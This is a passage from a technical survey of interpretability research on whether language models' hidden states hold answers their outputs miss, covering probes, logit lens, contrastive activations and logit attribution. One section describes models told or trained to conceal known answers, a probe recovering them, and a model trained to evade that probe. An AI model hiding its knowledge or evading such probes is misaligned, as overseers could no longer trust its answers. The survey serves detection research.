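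Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The average margin moved to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero and accuracy rose to 82%, while the ranking of the trials stayed largely the same. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and option order, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin got further from zero (rank correlation −0.93).

In larger models, the gap between the margin and the probe almost disappeared:

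| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when choosing the higher of the YES and NO logits | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. The logits still contained the verdict in most of these cases, so the problem was that the model did not follow the answer format.

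The probe's remaining advantage at 4B is small but measurable. It was right on 63% of the 82 trials that the model got wrong, or about 52 trials. Since its overall accuracy was 95.0%, it must also have been wrong on about 30 trials that the model got right. Replacing the model's answers with the probe's would therefore add about 22 correct answers in 1,200.

Villuri and colleagues use the two AUCs to diagnose why a model's answers are no better than chance:

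| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | a new cut-off or a better prompt |
| Concealed | near 0.5 | high | access to the hidden states |
| Absent | low | about equally low | nothing that only reads the model |

"Absent" means that a linear probe found nothing more than the margin did, though a more complex classifier might still find something. Some failures don't fit the table. For example, when the 4B model had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 under one option order. The margin separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly, but in reverse, so moving the cut-off can't correct the failure.

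The researchers tested their diagnosis on a task in which the candidate answer alone doesn't indicate whether it is correct. An ant moves around a grid, and the model is asked whether a stated final position is right. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path, and a probe that saw only the stated position had an AUC of exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the hidden-state probe 0.581, which suggests that the model hadn't computed the position. On paths of two or three moves, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704.

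The short paths fit the researchers' general claim less well than the logic task does. If a score's distance above 0.5 measures how much of the verdict it captures, the margin captured 83% of what the probe found on the logic task but only 43% on the short paths, where the signal was weak to begin with.

### Can a bad threshold explain hidden knowledge?

A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. Suppose that a model's output adds the same constant $c$ to the score of every answer. Then

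$$S(a_1) + c > S(a_2) + c \quad \text{exactly when} \quad S(a_1) > S(a_2)$$

The constant cancels even if it differs between questions, because $K$ only compares answers to the same question. P(True) uses a softmax over two reply options, so it always rises with the logit difference between them. A model that accepted every proposed answer could still have a $K$ of 1.

*Inside-Out* measures the quality of the score itself, while the rise from 50% to 81% concerns the decision made from a score. The gap in *Inside-Out* should therefore be compared with the gap between the two AUCs, 0.964 and 0.887. A constant can't explain either gap.

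A bias that differs between answers does not cancel. For example, the model may give "BMW" a high probability in many contexts because it is a common name. A probe trained on thousands of examples could learn to correct for such a bias, but so could a better output-based score, such as Holtzman and colleagues' method of dividing an answer's probability by its probability after a neutral phrase. Gekhman and colleagues' definition of hidden knowledge requires a probe to beat every output-based score, but they tested only three: the raw probability, the length-normalised probability and P(True).

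The comparison is also uneven because the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the output-based scores involved no training. A fairer comparison would use a classifier trained on the same questions with only output probabilities as input. If it matched the probe, someone with access to the logits could recover the knowledge, even though the output expresses it poorly.

### Cues in the answer

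The probe may also be relying on the wording of the answers. In the Volvo example, both correct answers share a word with the question and none of the incorrect ones do. A rule that ranked such answers higher would also get 8 out of 8, without using any facts about buses. The researchers excluded questions that contained the whole reference answer, but this rule works with only one shared word.

The probe may also have learned to favour neat, standard names because of how its training data was built. The correct examples were greedy answers that exactly matched the reference, while the incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature, which produces more odd or untidy text. The true answers that the researchers added to the candidates came from the dataset, so the probe would have favoured them too. This preference probably doesn't explain the whole result, because many incorrect candidates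 were also ordinary names and the true answer had to outscore all of them. The study reports no baseline that uses only the text of the answer, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Villuri and colleagues show how large such effects can be. When they removed the premises from the logic task, a probe could still tell valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were present, evidently because many of the invalid conclusions sounded implausible. On conclusions that only swapped the roles of two things, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. This second comparison is much better evidence that the hidden states represent whether the conclusion follows.

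They also had models write their own conclusions, which is closer to how most probe studies work. At 4B, a classifier using ten visible features of the answer, such as length and completeness, had an AUC of 0.947 under strict grading, compared with 0.818 for the hidden-state probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, so the errors were visible in the text. Crude labels based on keyword overlap made this worse because they reward certain visible features, and a probe that detects those features then appears to detect correctness.

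*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) compared answers to the same question, as *Inside-Out* did, but included baselines that used the text. The model had 2.6 billion parameters and ran its layers four times per token. A probe applied to the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles, before the model had stated an answer, gave the eventually correct attempt the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well. A selector that used only features such as length and token confidence also matched the probe at choosing among finished answers. The hidden states did contain information about correctness, but much of it was available without access to them.

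### Predicting an error is not finding the answer

Many probes predict only whether a model will answer correctly, and readers can easily mistake their results for evidence that the model retains an answer it doesn't output. Aijaz and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state just before the answer, using facts that a model usually got right and facts that it missed in all eight samples. The probes reached an AUC between 0.89 and 0.95 in three models, compared with at most 0.58 for question length alone and 0.60 for the subject's popularity alone. The probes were good at detecting that a model didn't know a fact, but these results don't show whether the model still retained the right answer.

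Question difficulty is the main confounder in such studies. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used categories of questions on which accuracy ranged from about 20% to 62%, so a classifier could do well by recognising the category. Hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over the best baseline that used only features of the prompt, which was within the variation between test splits.

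A stricter control is to train the probe on a different model's hidden states. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model such as Qwen would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model, such as Llama, that had read the same question. Over the full test sets, the model's own states had no consistent advantage. The probes may detect only how difficult a question is, but the result could also arise because the models succeed and fail on mostly the same questions. They agreed on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that detected what Llama specifically knows would usually be right about Qwen too.

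The researchers therefore looked at the questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states predicted its success better than the other model's did, by about 5%, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. There was no advantage on mathematics questions. This suggests that the states contain some information about the model's own recall of facts, but far less than a probe's reported accuracy implies. Repeating the *Inside-Out* experiment with another model's hidden states would show how much its ranking depends on the original model's own knowledge.

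### From the written answer to the full hidden state

Researchers can compare levels of access directly by training a classifier at each one. Fedzechkina and colleagues did this with questions about images. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a classifier had to tell whether the object in question was large or small, so guessing would give 50% accuracy:

| What the classifier could read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The logits for "yes" and "no" | 56% |
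| The tuned lens's scores for the same two tokens at every layer | 81% |
| About 70 final logits | 81% |
| Several hundred final logits | 87% |
| The best layer's hidden state | 89% |

The tuned lens had no advantage over an equal number of final logits, even though its scores came from all the layers. Giving the classifier only the 20 highest logits for each query, a restriction many commercial interfaces impose, limited its accuracy to 67%. The experiment tested object size in images rather than answers to factual questions, but it shows that a two-token margin can miss a lot of information that is still in the output. A probe that beats the margin therefore does not show that the information is absent from the other logits.

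*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared how well hidden states and logit-lens features predict whether a model's answer to a factual question is correct. The lens features included the entropy of the decoded distribution and the rank of the model's chosen token. They had the higher AUC in 11 of 12 combinations of six models and two datasets. On the trivia questions, AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.85 for the lens features and from 0.62 to 0.77 for the best layer's hidden states. This shows that a weak hidden-state classifier can miss information that a few simple summaries of the decoded probabilities preserve. It doesn't show that hidden states contain less information, because the lens features covered every layer and position, while the hidden-state classifier used only one layer and the first answer token.

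Lens features from earlier layers predicted correctness better than those from the final layer alone in every model. The final layer's features were the most useful individually, so the earlier layers seem to have added to the output's information without replacing it. Part of the gain may come simply from using several dozen layers instead of one.

Comparisons between a probe and the model's written answer are the hardest to interpret. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on sorting requests into eight classes by the kind of tool they required. Probes got 92 to 95% right, and the models did much worse when they had to name the class. But the probes learned the classes from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models saw only four examples, so the models may have represented the requests well but not learned the researchers' categories. A stronger result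 came from 220 requests with misleading wording, on which the probes beat the best text-based classifier by 20 to 24 percentage points, showing that the hidden states offered something the words alone did not.

### Known, concealed and unlearned answers

Errors that a model makes on instruction provide a useful test, because the researcher has independent evidence that the model knows the answer. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a method from criminal investigation in which a suspect sees the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives. The Probe of Internal Recognition shows a model a multiple-choice question and reads the hidden state at the last token of each option. It first computes a direction from questions that the model answers correctly:

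$$w = \text{average of}\;\big(h_{\text{correct option}} - \text{mean } h_{\text{other options}}\big)$$

For a new question, the classifier multiplies each option's hidden state by $w$ and picks the option with the highest result. Ten questions with known answers were enough to find a good direction $w$ in Gemma 2 9B.

Dingeto then told eight models to give wrong answers to questions they knew. The probe picked the right option in 70 to 87% of cases, depending on the model. On questions the models didn't know, it did so in 28 to 40% of cases, where guessing would give about 25%. Results were similar for models that had learned in training to hide what they knew, mostly between 85 and 93%. In one such model, a direction taken from the original version found 82% of the concealed answers. A classifier that saw only the text of the options found 30%, so the wording of the options can't explain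 the result.

The evidence is weaker for open questions, which have no options to choose from. Dingeto collected candidate answers by sampling, and the probe found the concealed answer in 74% of cases. A text-only classifier found it in 68%, presumably because the true answer was often the one most obviously related to the question.

In Gemma 2 9B, the signal was strongest at layer 24 of 43. Near the output, it fell almost to the level seen for questions whose answers the model didn't know, so the last layers alone would have shown little trace of the concealed answer. In the logic task, by contrast, most of the information about the verdict was present in the logits, but the model wasn't trying to produce a wrong answer in that task.

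Unlearning is further training that aims to remove specific knowledge. After one such procedure, the probe's success on the targeted subject dropped from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for unknown questions. The drop was less complete in some other models. In a run that targeted a single subject, success on two related subjects also fell by a quarter to a third, so the procedure may have partly scrambled the hidden states that the probe reads. Light retraining can bring some of the knowledge back, so Dingeto does not claim that it is gone for good. The probe also can't distinguish an erased fact from one that the model never learned. A model trained to evade the probe did so while keeping its abilities.

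The probe rarely found the right option on unknown questions, which the models got wrong even when they tried to answer correctly, as in ordinary mistakes. But the probe's direction comes from questions on which the right option was also the one the model would choose, so it may detect the model's preferred answer, which is wrong when the model makes an ordinary mistake. The probe would then miss a correct answer that came a close second, so its low scores don't rule out that the model retained that answer.

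## Comparing activations between matched prompts

The direction of Dingeto's probe is the hidden state at the correct option minus the average hidden state at the other options. Researchers can also subtract hidden states between whole prompts. They write a contrast pair, two prompts that differ in one controlled respect, then run the model on both and subtract one run's hidden states from the other's. The parts that the two runs share cancel out.

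*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) gives an example from Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. In the middle layers, the logit lens decodes both "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" as common words such as "not" and "more". When one prompt's activations are subtracted from the other's, the same layers decode as "delicious" and "flavor" in one direction and "grooming" and "Paw" in the other. To study a retained answer, a researcher could pair a prompt that the model answers correctly with a rewording that it gets wrong, and look for the layer where the two runs diverge.

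### From two runs to one number

The first step is to subtract the hidden states of prompts $a$ and $b$ at each layer, reading both at the same position:

$$d_\ell = h_\ell(a) - h_\ell(b)$$

Comparing activations between matched prompts assumes that the activations differ only because of the intended contrast. If the prompts also differ in length or final word, the difference in activations will reflect that too.

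The next step is to average over $N$ pairs:

$$D_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_{\ell,i}$$

Averaging over many pairs reduces accidental differences but not systematic ones. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) states that a difference of means isolates the intended property only if everything else has a similar mean in both groups. *CG-Probes* (2026), which applies the method to text embeddings of patients' questions, warns that differences in length, register or writing style can build up in the average even when both members of each pair share a topic.

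The last step is to project the result onto the answers of interest. Each token has its own row $w$ in the unembedding, so the projection is

$$s_\ell = (w_{\text{correct}} - w_{\text{wrong}}) \cdot D_\ell$$

The formula uses the difference between two rows because a single token's row points mostly in a direction that all tokens share (*Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, 2026). The formula is exact at the end of the network. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses the same product to compute how far a change in the final state moves the log-odds between two tokens. At earlier layers, the projection relies on the logit lens's assumption that the hidden state already has the final layer's format.

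Averaging the activation differences before projecting them only makes sense if every prompt pair has the same two candidate answers, such as "yes" and "no". If the candidates are Canberra and Sydney for one pair and Ottawa and Toronto for another, the researcher has to project each difference onto its own two answers first and then average the resulting numbers.

The formula also omits the final normalisation. If the two states have different sizes, subtracting them before normalising gives a somewhat different result from normalising first. Tuomi skips the normalisation and reports that this doesn't change the top five decoded tokens. Without it, however, the size of the difference can't be compared across layers, because the residual stream grows with depth.

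### A distance, not a probability

In the Canberra example, Canberra's margin over Sydney was +3 on the reworded prompt and −2 on the failing prompt. Ignoring normalisation, the projection at the last layer is the difference between these margins, 3 − (−2) = 5. It would also be 5 if the margins were +6 and +1, although Canberra would then outscore Sydney on both prompts. Considering only the two cities, a 5-point rise takes Canberra's probability from 12% to 95% in the first case and from 73% to 99.8% in the second.

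Researchers can put the difference itself through the softmax. Du, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, using two reasoning models and 200 school mathematics problems. They gave each model every problem twice, asking once for detailed reasoning and once for concise reasoning. At layer 15 of the 28 layers in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the average difference decoded as words like "detailed" and "extensive", and the reversed difference as "concise" and "shorter". The researchers then tracked the total probability of such words from layer to layer.

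Those probabilities sum to 1, but they don't describe what the model was about to write in either run. The normalisation also rescales the difference to a standard size, so two runs that hardly differ can produce a distribution as sharply peaked as two that differ a lot. Measuring retained probability therefore requires decoding the failed run by itself. The comparison run then shows how unusual that probability is.

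### When the middle layers prefer the wrong answer

The projection of a contrast is the margin in one context minus the margin in the other, or a difference in differences. One 2026 study computed this number at every layer with the logit lens, using pairs of prompts built so that the right answer to one is the wrong answer to the other:

$$\text{DiD}_\ell = \big[z_c(a) - z_r(a)\big]_\ell - \big[z_c(b) - z_r(b)\big]_\ell$$

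Here $z_c$ and $z_r$ are the decoded logits of the two candidate words, $c$ and $r$. Word $c$ is correct in context $a$, and word $r$ is correct in context $b$.

Suppose that context $a$ is "The door is not open. The door is" and context $b$ is "The door is open. The door is". At some layer, "closed" has a margin of 0.9 over "open" in context $a$ and 1.4 in context $b$. Both margins are positive because the layer has a general bias towards "closed", perhaps because it is the more frequent word. The difference is 0.9 − 1.4 = −0.5, so the information about the door shifts the margin in the wrong direction. A researcher who looked only at context $a$ would miss this and conclude that the layer had the right answer.

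The subtraction removes a lean toward one answer only if the lean is equally strong in both contexts. If the word "not" made "closed" more likely regardless of what followed it, the lean would not cancel. The result also describes the two prompts together, so we can't conclude from −0.5 that the model would answer context $a$ wrongly.

The study used 278 prompt pairs whose answers depended on a negation or a swapped value, and tested 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The models' preference typically turned towards the wrong answer somewhere between about 25% and 90% of the way through the network, and the late layers then corrected it. This is the reverse of late suppression, in which late layers override a correct answer.

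Because the lens has its own biases, the researchers checked the dip by transplanting hidden states in the style of Patchscopes. The dip still appeared, but its size varied greatly by model family, from about 0.30 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.02 for Llama-3-8B. The researchers warn that the plain lens can overstate a family's dip by up to thirty-fold. Instruction tuning deepened the dip in Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion or more parameters, made it shallower in Llama-3-8B, and had an intermediate effect in Mistral-7B.

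Damaging the models gave some independent support for the idea that the items with the deepest dips depend on a late correction. When the researchers compressed or removed late layers, these items were three to seven times more likely to flip to the wrong answer. Storing the weights at lower numerical precision also caused errors, but the dip didn't predict which items would fail. A training experiment showed that the dip can grow without appearing in the model's answers. After fine-tuning on correct outputs alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered every held-out item correctly, while its transplant-measured dip rose from 0.13 to 0.36. The core evidence comes from short artificial sentences with one-token answers, though the dip also predicted which items would fail under similar layer damage in more natural short scenarios.

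These results make it harder to interpret a correct answer found in the middle layers of a failed run. Researchers who decode only failed runs can find only reversals from right to wrong, while those who decode only successful runs can find only reversals from wrong to right. To claim that late layers do more harm than good, a study would need to count both kinds of reversal over the same questions. Halawi and colleagues came close to this by comparing accuracy with and without the late layers on both swapped and correct labels.

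### Prompts that work and prompts that fail

Researchers can also compare a prompt that succeeds with one that fails on the same task. One study looked for attention heads whose output decodes to words describing the task, such as "capital" when the task is to name a country's capital. The same heads were active whether the prompt stated the task in an instruction or implied it through examples, and they were less active on prompts that failed.

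To test whether the weak activation mattered, the researchers averaged the heads' output over successful prompts and added it to failed ones at increasing strength. This corrected some of the failures. It also increased the correct answer's logit at the heads that retrieve answers, so the missing task signal seems to have weakened retrieval. In such cases the correct answer never receives much support for the last layers to suppress. The effect of these heads ranged from about 10% to 90% across tasks, so other mechanisms must also matter.

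Some failed prompts activated the wrong task. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model should have named the maker, Dodge, but it answered "America". The example "Hwasong-6: North Korea" fits both "product and maker" and "product and country". Ambiguous prompts like this one activated fewer heads for the intended task than unambiguous prompts did, and activated the heads for the competing task more strongly.

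A study of false claims reached a different conclusion about where failure begins. One prompt asked for a summary of Einstein's Nobel Prize speech on relativity, although he won the prize for his work on the photoelectric effect. Models usually pointed out such errors when the request stood alone, but often went along with them when it came with ordinary task instructions, such as to write a thesis, keep to a word limit or leave out extra explanation. This affected 19 to 90% of the claims, depending on which of the eight models was tested, though a claim counted as affected if the model accepted it in any of up to ten versions with such instructions.

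For 134 false claims that Qwen3.5-9B corrected in the bare prompt but not in a wrapped one, the researchers compared, between the two prompts, the model's hidden states at the claim's tokens and the probabilities it assigned to those tokens. They concluded that the model still registered the error under task instructions, and that the hidden states diverged in the middle layers, where the model settled on complying with the request.

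The behavioural result is convincing, since the same model corrected the same claim in another prompt. The evidence that it recognised the error during the failed run is weaker. The study compared two hidden states by their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way. If a state consists of a shared part of length 10 and a perpendicular part of length 2 that marks the claim as false, removing the second part completely would still leave a cosine of 0.98. Surprise is also an imperfect measure, because a claim can be surprising without being recognised as false. A more direct test would decode the margin of the true fact over the false one in both runs. Adding the average difference between the two sets of prompts to a middle layer did make the model correct more claims, but this could have made the model more likely to object in general without restoring any particular fact.

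Tuomi used matched prompts to look for cases where the model had no fact to retain. Phi-2 completed "Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the" with "Tesla coil", and credited an invented Ludvig von Vogelkirche with the first practical electric motor. Near the end of the network, the difference in activations between the two runs decoded as "alternating" and "electric" on Tesla's side, but only as fragments of the name on Vogelkirche's side. The contrast held when the invented name had the same number of tokens as the real one. It also distinguished a real mountain from an invented one, although Phi-2 gave heights for both with nearly the same confidence. The output's uncertainty would not have distinguished them.

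### Right and wrong answers to one question

Researchers can also keep the question fixed and append different answers to it. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, subtracted the average state after the incorrect answers from the state after the correct one, averaged this over 50 questions, and scored new answers by how far their states pointed in the resulting direction. For comparison, they built a second direction from the difference between the correct answer and no answer at all. Both had to choose among the options of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions:

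| | Answer's output probability | Correct minus no answer | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0% | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 35.1% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4% | 27.6% | 66.5% |

The direction in the middle column was several times more consistent across questions than the one on the right, but it did worse than the output probability in every model. It reliably captured the effect of appending any answer, so a researcher who chose a direction by its consistency would have chosen the wrong one.

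The table includes only one output-based score, and a better one might do as well as the direction. Armstrong and colleagues later retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which casts doubt on the direction's advantage over the output. In the original version, they reported their largest gains, 38 to 52 percentage points across five models, on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. They also found that in two of three models, the TruthfulQA direction was nearly at right angles to the directions from science and general-knowledge questions. They took this to mean that models represent several kinds of correctness separately. It could also mean that each direction picks up wording typical of the wrong answers in its own dataset.

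Another study followed the states after right and wrong answers through the whole network. It gave seven models with 1 to 13 billion parameters 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport. One asked whether a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, should take aspirin or acetaminophen for a headache. The researchers forced the model to read each answer in turn and measured how far, and in what direction, the answer moved the hidden state away from its position after the question alone:

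$$v_\ell^{+} = h_\ell(q, \text{correct}) - h_\ell(q) \qquad v_\ell^{-} = h_\ell(q, \text{incorrect}) - h_\ell(q)$$

On average, the lengths of the two displacements were within about 6% of each other, but the angle between them grew through the middle layers. Measuring only the size of the change would have missed the difference between right and wrong answers. The researchers also used the logit lens to compute the correct token's share of the two answers' combined probability. In LLaMA-2 13B, this share ended at 0.77 after the correct answer and fell to 0.08 in a late layer after the incorrect one. Five other models showed the same pattern to varying degrees. The seventh, Qwen2 1.5B, did not, probably because its tokenizer split some answers and the researchers read the wrong position.

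The researchers say this suggests that the model rejects wrong answers, but they acknowledge that it may instead be conforming to the token it was made to read. If anything, the results fit conformity better, because after either answer the lens gave more probability to the one already in the text, and logit-lens readings are known to be biased towards the input token in some models. Comparing 0.08, the lowest value at any layer, with 0.77, the final value, also exaggerates the contrast. Forcing the model to read an unrelated word would help to separate the two explanations, but the study didn't include this control.

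Activation patching did not locate a cause. The researchers copied one layer's state at a time from the run with the correct answer into the run with the incorrect one. In LLaMA-2 13B, the average recovery of the correct token was about zero at every depth. In Mistral 7B, it was 0.32 on the hardest kind of question (standard deviation 0.96), and no group of layers stood out. A third model appeared to recover fully at every layer, including the first, which can't yet contain the answer. The researchers traced this to a coding error and excluded the model. The difference between the runs may depend on many layers together, or on something that copying a single layer can't transfer.

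### How the choice of pairs affects the result

A tiny unintended difference between prompts can dominate the result of subtracting their activations. In Phi-2, the hidden state of the first token is about twenty times as large as the others. When Tuomi wrote "the" instead of "The" at the start of the cold-dog prompt, the highest-ranked food word at layer 20 fell from rank 3 to rank 12. Changing the last word from "dull" to "boring" made the difference between the activations of two otherwise well-matched prompts roughly six to ten times as large at layer 1, and word endings such as "ers" and "ly" replaced the relevant vocabulary until the last few layers. Starting both prompts with the same few words, ending them with the same token, and putting the intended difference in between avoids these problems.

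The result also depends on the token at which activations are compared. In "The capital of Japan is" and "The currency of Japan is", the same word follows "Japan", so the difference at "Japan" decodes as words about places and money. At "is", one token later, it decodes as names of cities and currencies. Someone looking for a retained answer needs the comparison at "is", although the one at "Japan" may show whether the model represented the question correctly.

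Researchers choose each pair of prompts so that the model outputs the correct answer for one but not the other. This selection guarantees that the projection at the last layer favours the correct answer, so only earlier layers can provide new information. Comparing two successful prompts with different wordings would show how much of the difference at those layers comes from wording alone.

The average can also have the opposite sign from most pairs. If 80 pairs have a difference-in-differences of +0.5 and 20 have −4.5, the average is −0.5, even though the preference is in the right direction in 80% of pairs. Reporting the share of pairs with each sign would reveal this, takes no extra work, and would make results such as Mistral's 0.32 ± 0.96 easier to interpret.

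A large difference in activations need not affect the answer. At layer 20, the hot-dog and cold-dog states differ along directions for edibility (by 21 units), being a pet (20) and temperature (15). Tuomi moved the cold-dog state along each direction and measured how far the next-word prediction shifted from animals towards food, on a scale from 0 to 1. Temperature had no effect. Edibility alone shifted the prediction by 0.03 and pet status alone by 0.01, but moving the state along both shifted it by 0.98. Testing only one direction at a time would have suggested that none of the three mattered.

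*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) describes a similar false lead in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model gave 9.11 as larger than 9.8 in a question-and-answer format, but answered correctly in a plainer one. At layer 10, formatting tokens accounted for 75.6% of the attention output in the failing format and 59.4% in the working one, but setting the share to values between 40 and 60% did not correct the error. Copying whole layers from the working format into the failing one produced gibberish, because two prompts with the same meaning can have hidden states too different to exchange.

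The words that appear in a decoded difference also depend on the individual network. Tuomi ran four contrasts through five versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random starting weights. The versions' lists of the ten highest-ranked tokens had an average overlap of only 0.08, where 1 means identical lists. But in all 20 combinations of version and contrast, the difference favoured a set of words chosen to represent the concept over a set representing its opposite. This is a good reason to fix the correct and wrong answers in advance and project onto them, instead of searching a list of decoded tokens for something that looks right.

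Fixing the answers doesn't help if the unembedding can't decode the difference. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top food word ranked only 60th at the word "dog" in "hot dog", and averaging over five comparison prompts raised it to 20th. But a probe trained on ordinary food and animal nouns classified the same hidden state as food with near certainty.

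## Following a correct answer and a false rival through the layers

A researcher who fixes a correct and a wrong answer in advance can also follow both through a single run. The researcher takes a question that the model answers correctly, puts a false statement in front of it, and records the logits of the true and false answers at every layer. This could be called "counterfactual tracking", although the phrase has no settled definition. Ortu, Jin and colleagues published the fullest version of the procedure in *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024).

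A false answer can also come from wrongly labelled examples, like those Halawi and colleagues used, or from a user who insists on a mistake. A single false sentence is easier to study because the researcher knows which token the model could copy.

### Apple against Google

Ortu and colleagues built 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where the true answer is "Apple" and the false one is "Google". They drew the facts from CounterFact, a dataset that gives each fact a plausible false alternative. They meant to keep only facts with one-token answers that the model completed correctly without the false sentence. Their main model was GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

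At the output, the false token scored higher than the true one in 96% of prompts. Yet under the logit lens, the true token's average logit at the last position rose at every layer, from less than 1 near the start to around 15 at the end. The false token's logit rose over a similar range. The two logits stayed close for the first five layers, and then the false token's was higher by a growing margin.

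On average, then, the true answer's logit was still rising, but it lost because its rival's rose more. This differs from the late suppression that Datta and colleagues describe in letter counting, where they hold that the last layers act against the correct answer. But adding the same amount to every token's logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the two curves show how the margin between the answers developed, but not how much probability "Apple" had at any layer.

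The answers also appeared at different places in the prompt. In the early layers, the lens showed the true answer mainly at the subject, "iPhone", where the first MLP raised its average logit in the second sentence from about 0.9 to 1.9. The false answer was strongest at "Google". Attention then moved information about both to the last position.

### Splitting a logit into contributions

To find out which parts of the network favour each answer, researchers use direct logit attribution, which Rana also applied to forbidden words. Because the final hidden state is a sum, each token's logit is a sum too. Leaving out constant terms, the logit of token $y$ is

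$$z_y = \sum_i \frac{w_y \cdot (\gamma \odot c_i)}{\sigma}$$

Here $c_i$ is the output of component $i$, and $w_y$ is the unembedding row for token $y$. The final normalisation multiplies each entry by a learned scale $\gamma$ and divides by $\sigma$, which measures the spread of the final hidden state's entries. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) explains that fixing $\sigma$ at its value from the actual run makes the terms add up.

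Suppose that the Canberra prompt now begins with "Redefine: The capital of Australia is Sydney", and that the final logits are still 6 and 8. The contributions might look like this:

| Component | Canberra | Sydney | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token vector | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Middle MLPs | 4 | 2.5 | +1.5 |
| Head that copies from the prompt | 0.5 | 5 | −4.5 |
| Head that opposes copying | 0 | −1 | +1 |
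| Last MLP | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **6** | **8** | **−2** |

No component lowers Canberra's logit. Canberra loses because one head adds 5 points to Sydney's.

Ortu and colleagues found much the same pattern in GPT-2. The first five layers barely affected the margin, and in later layers attention affected it more than the MLPs did. Four heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) strongly favoured the false answer. One head in layer 10 and one in layer 11 favoured the true answer, and together they accounted for almost 70% of all contributions towards it. All six heads attended mainly to the false token. The two that favoured the true answer lowered the false one, "Google", by about 1.1 points each rather than raising the true one, "Apple". As a result, the last layer's attention moved the margin 0.8 points towards the truth, whereas late suppression would have moved it away.

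These heads also affected the output. When the researchers multiplied the two heads' attention to the false token by five, the true answer won in 50% of prompts instead of 4%. When they removed both heads, it won in only 0.65%.

### Why the contributions can mislead

The table alone doesn't determine what the margin would be without the copying head, because removing a head also changes $\sigma$, which affects every other term. If $\sigma$ stayed fixed, the margin would lose the head's −4.5 and rise from −2 to +2.5, so the model would answer "Canberra". If $\sigma$ fell by a fifth, the remaining contributions would grow by a quarter and the margin would be about +3.1.

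Errors of this kind can be large. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared each attention head's attribution with the effect of subtracting its output from the final state and normalising again. In the original GPT-2 model, the attribution differed from the true effect by 49% on average. In a version fine-tuned to work without normalisation, the error was zero. But in a single run, $\sigma$ is the same for every token, so it changes the size of a margin but not its sign.

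Removing one component can also change what others contribute. Without the copying head, the head that opposes copying might have nothing to act on, and its +1 would disappear too. The margin would then rise to +1.5, a gain of 3.5 points instead of the 4.5 that the table assigns to the copying head. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) argues that attribution tends to overstate the effect of removing a component for this reason, so it uses activation patching alongside attribution.

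A negative contribution may have nothing to do with the answer. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) examined a four-layer model in which six of the eight heads in layer 2 together erased about 91% of what one head in layer 0 had written. Blocking the six heads from reading that output prevented most of the erasing. If the early head's output happens to point towards "Canberra", attribution will count the early head as supporting Canberra and the later heads as suppressing it, even though the later heads may only be clearing away information that the model no longer needs.

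### Recalling a fact or copying a word

Two groups repeated the iPhone experiment and found problems with the prompts. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-2 could recall the facts without the false sentence. The model ranked the true token first in only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, so in almost half of them the false sentence could not have displaced a correct top answer. Pythia-6.9B, the other model in the original study, ranked the true token first in 9,137. The main result still held on a corrected set of 6,098 prompts, where the true answer outranked the false one only 5% of the time.

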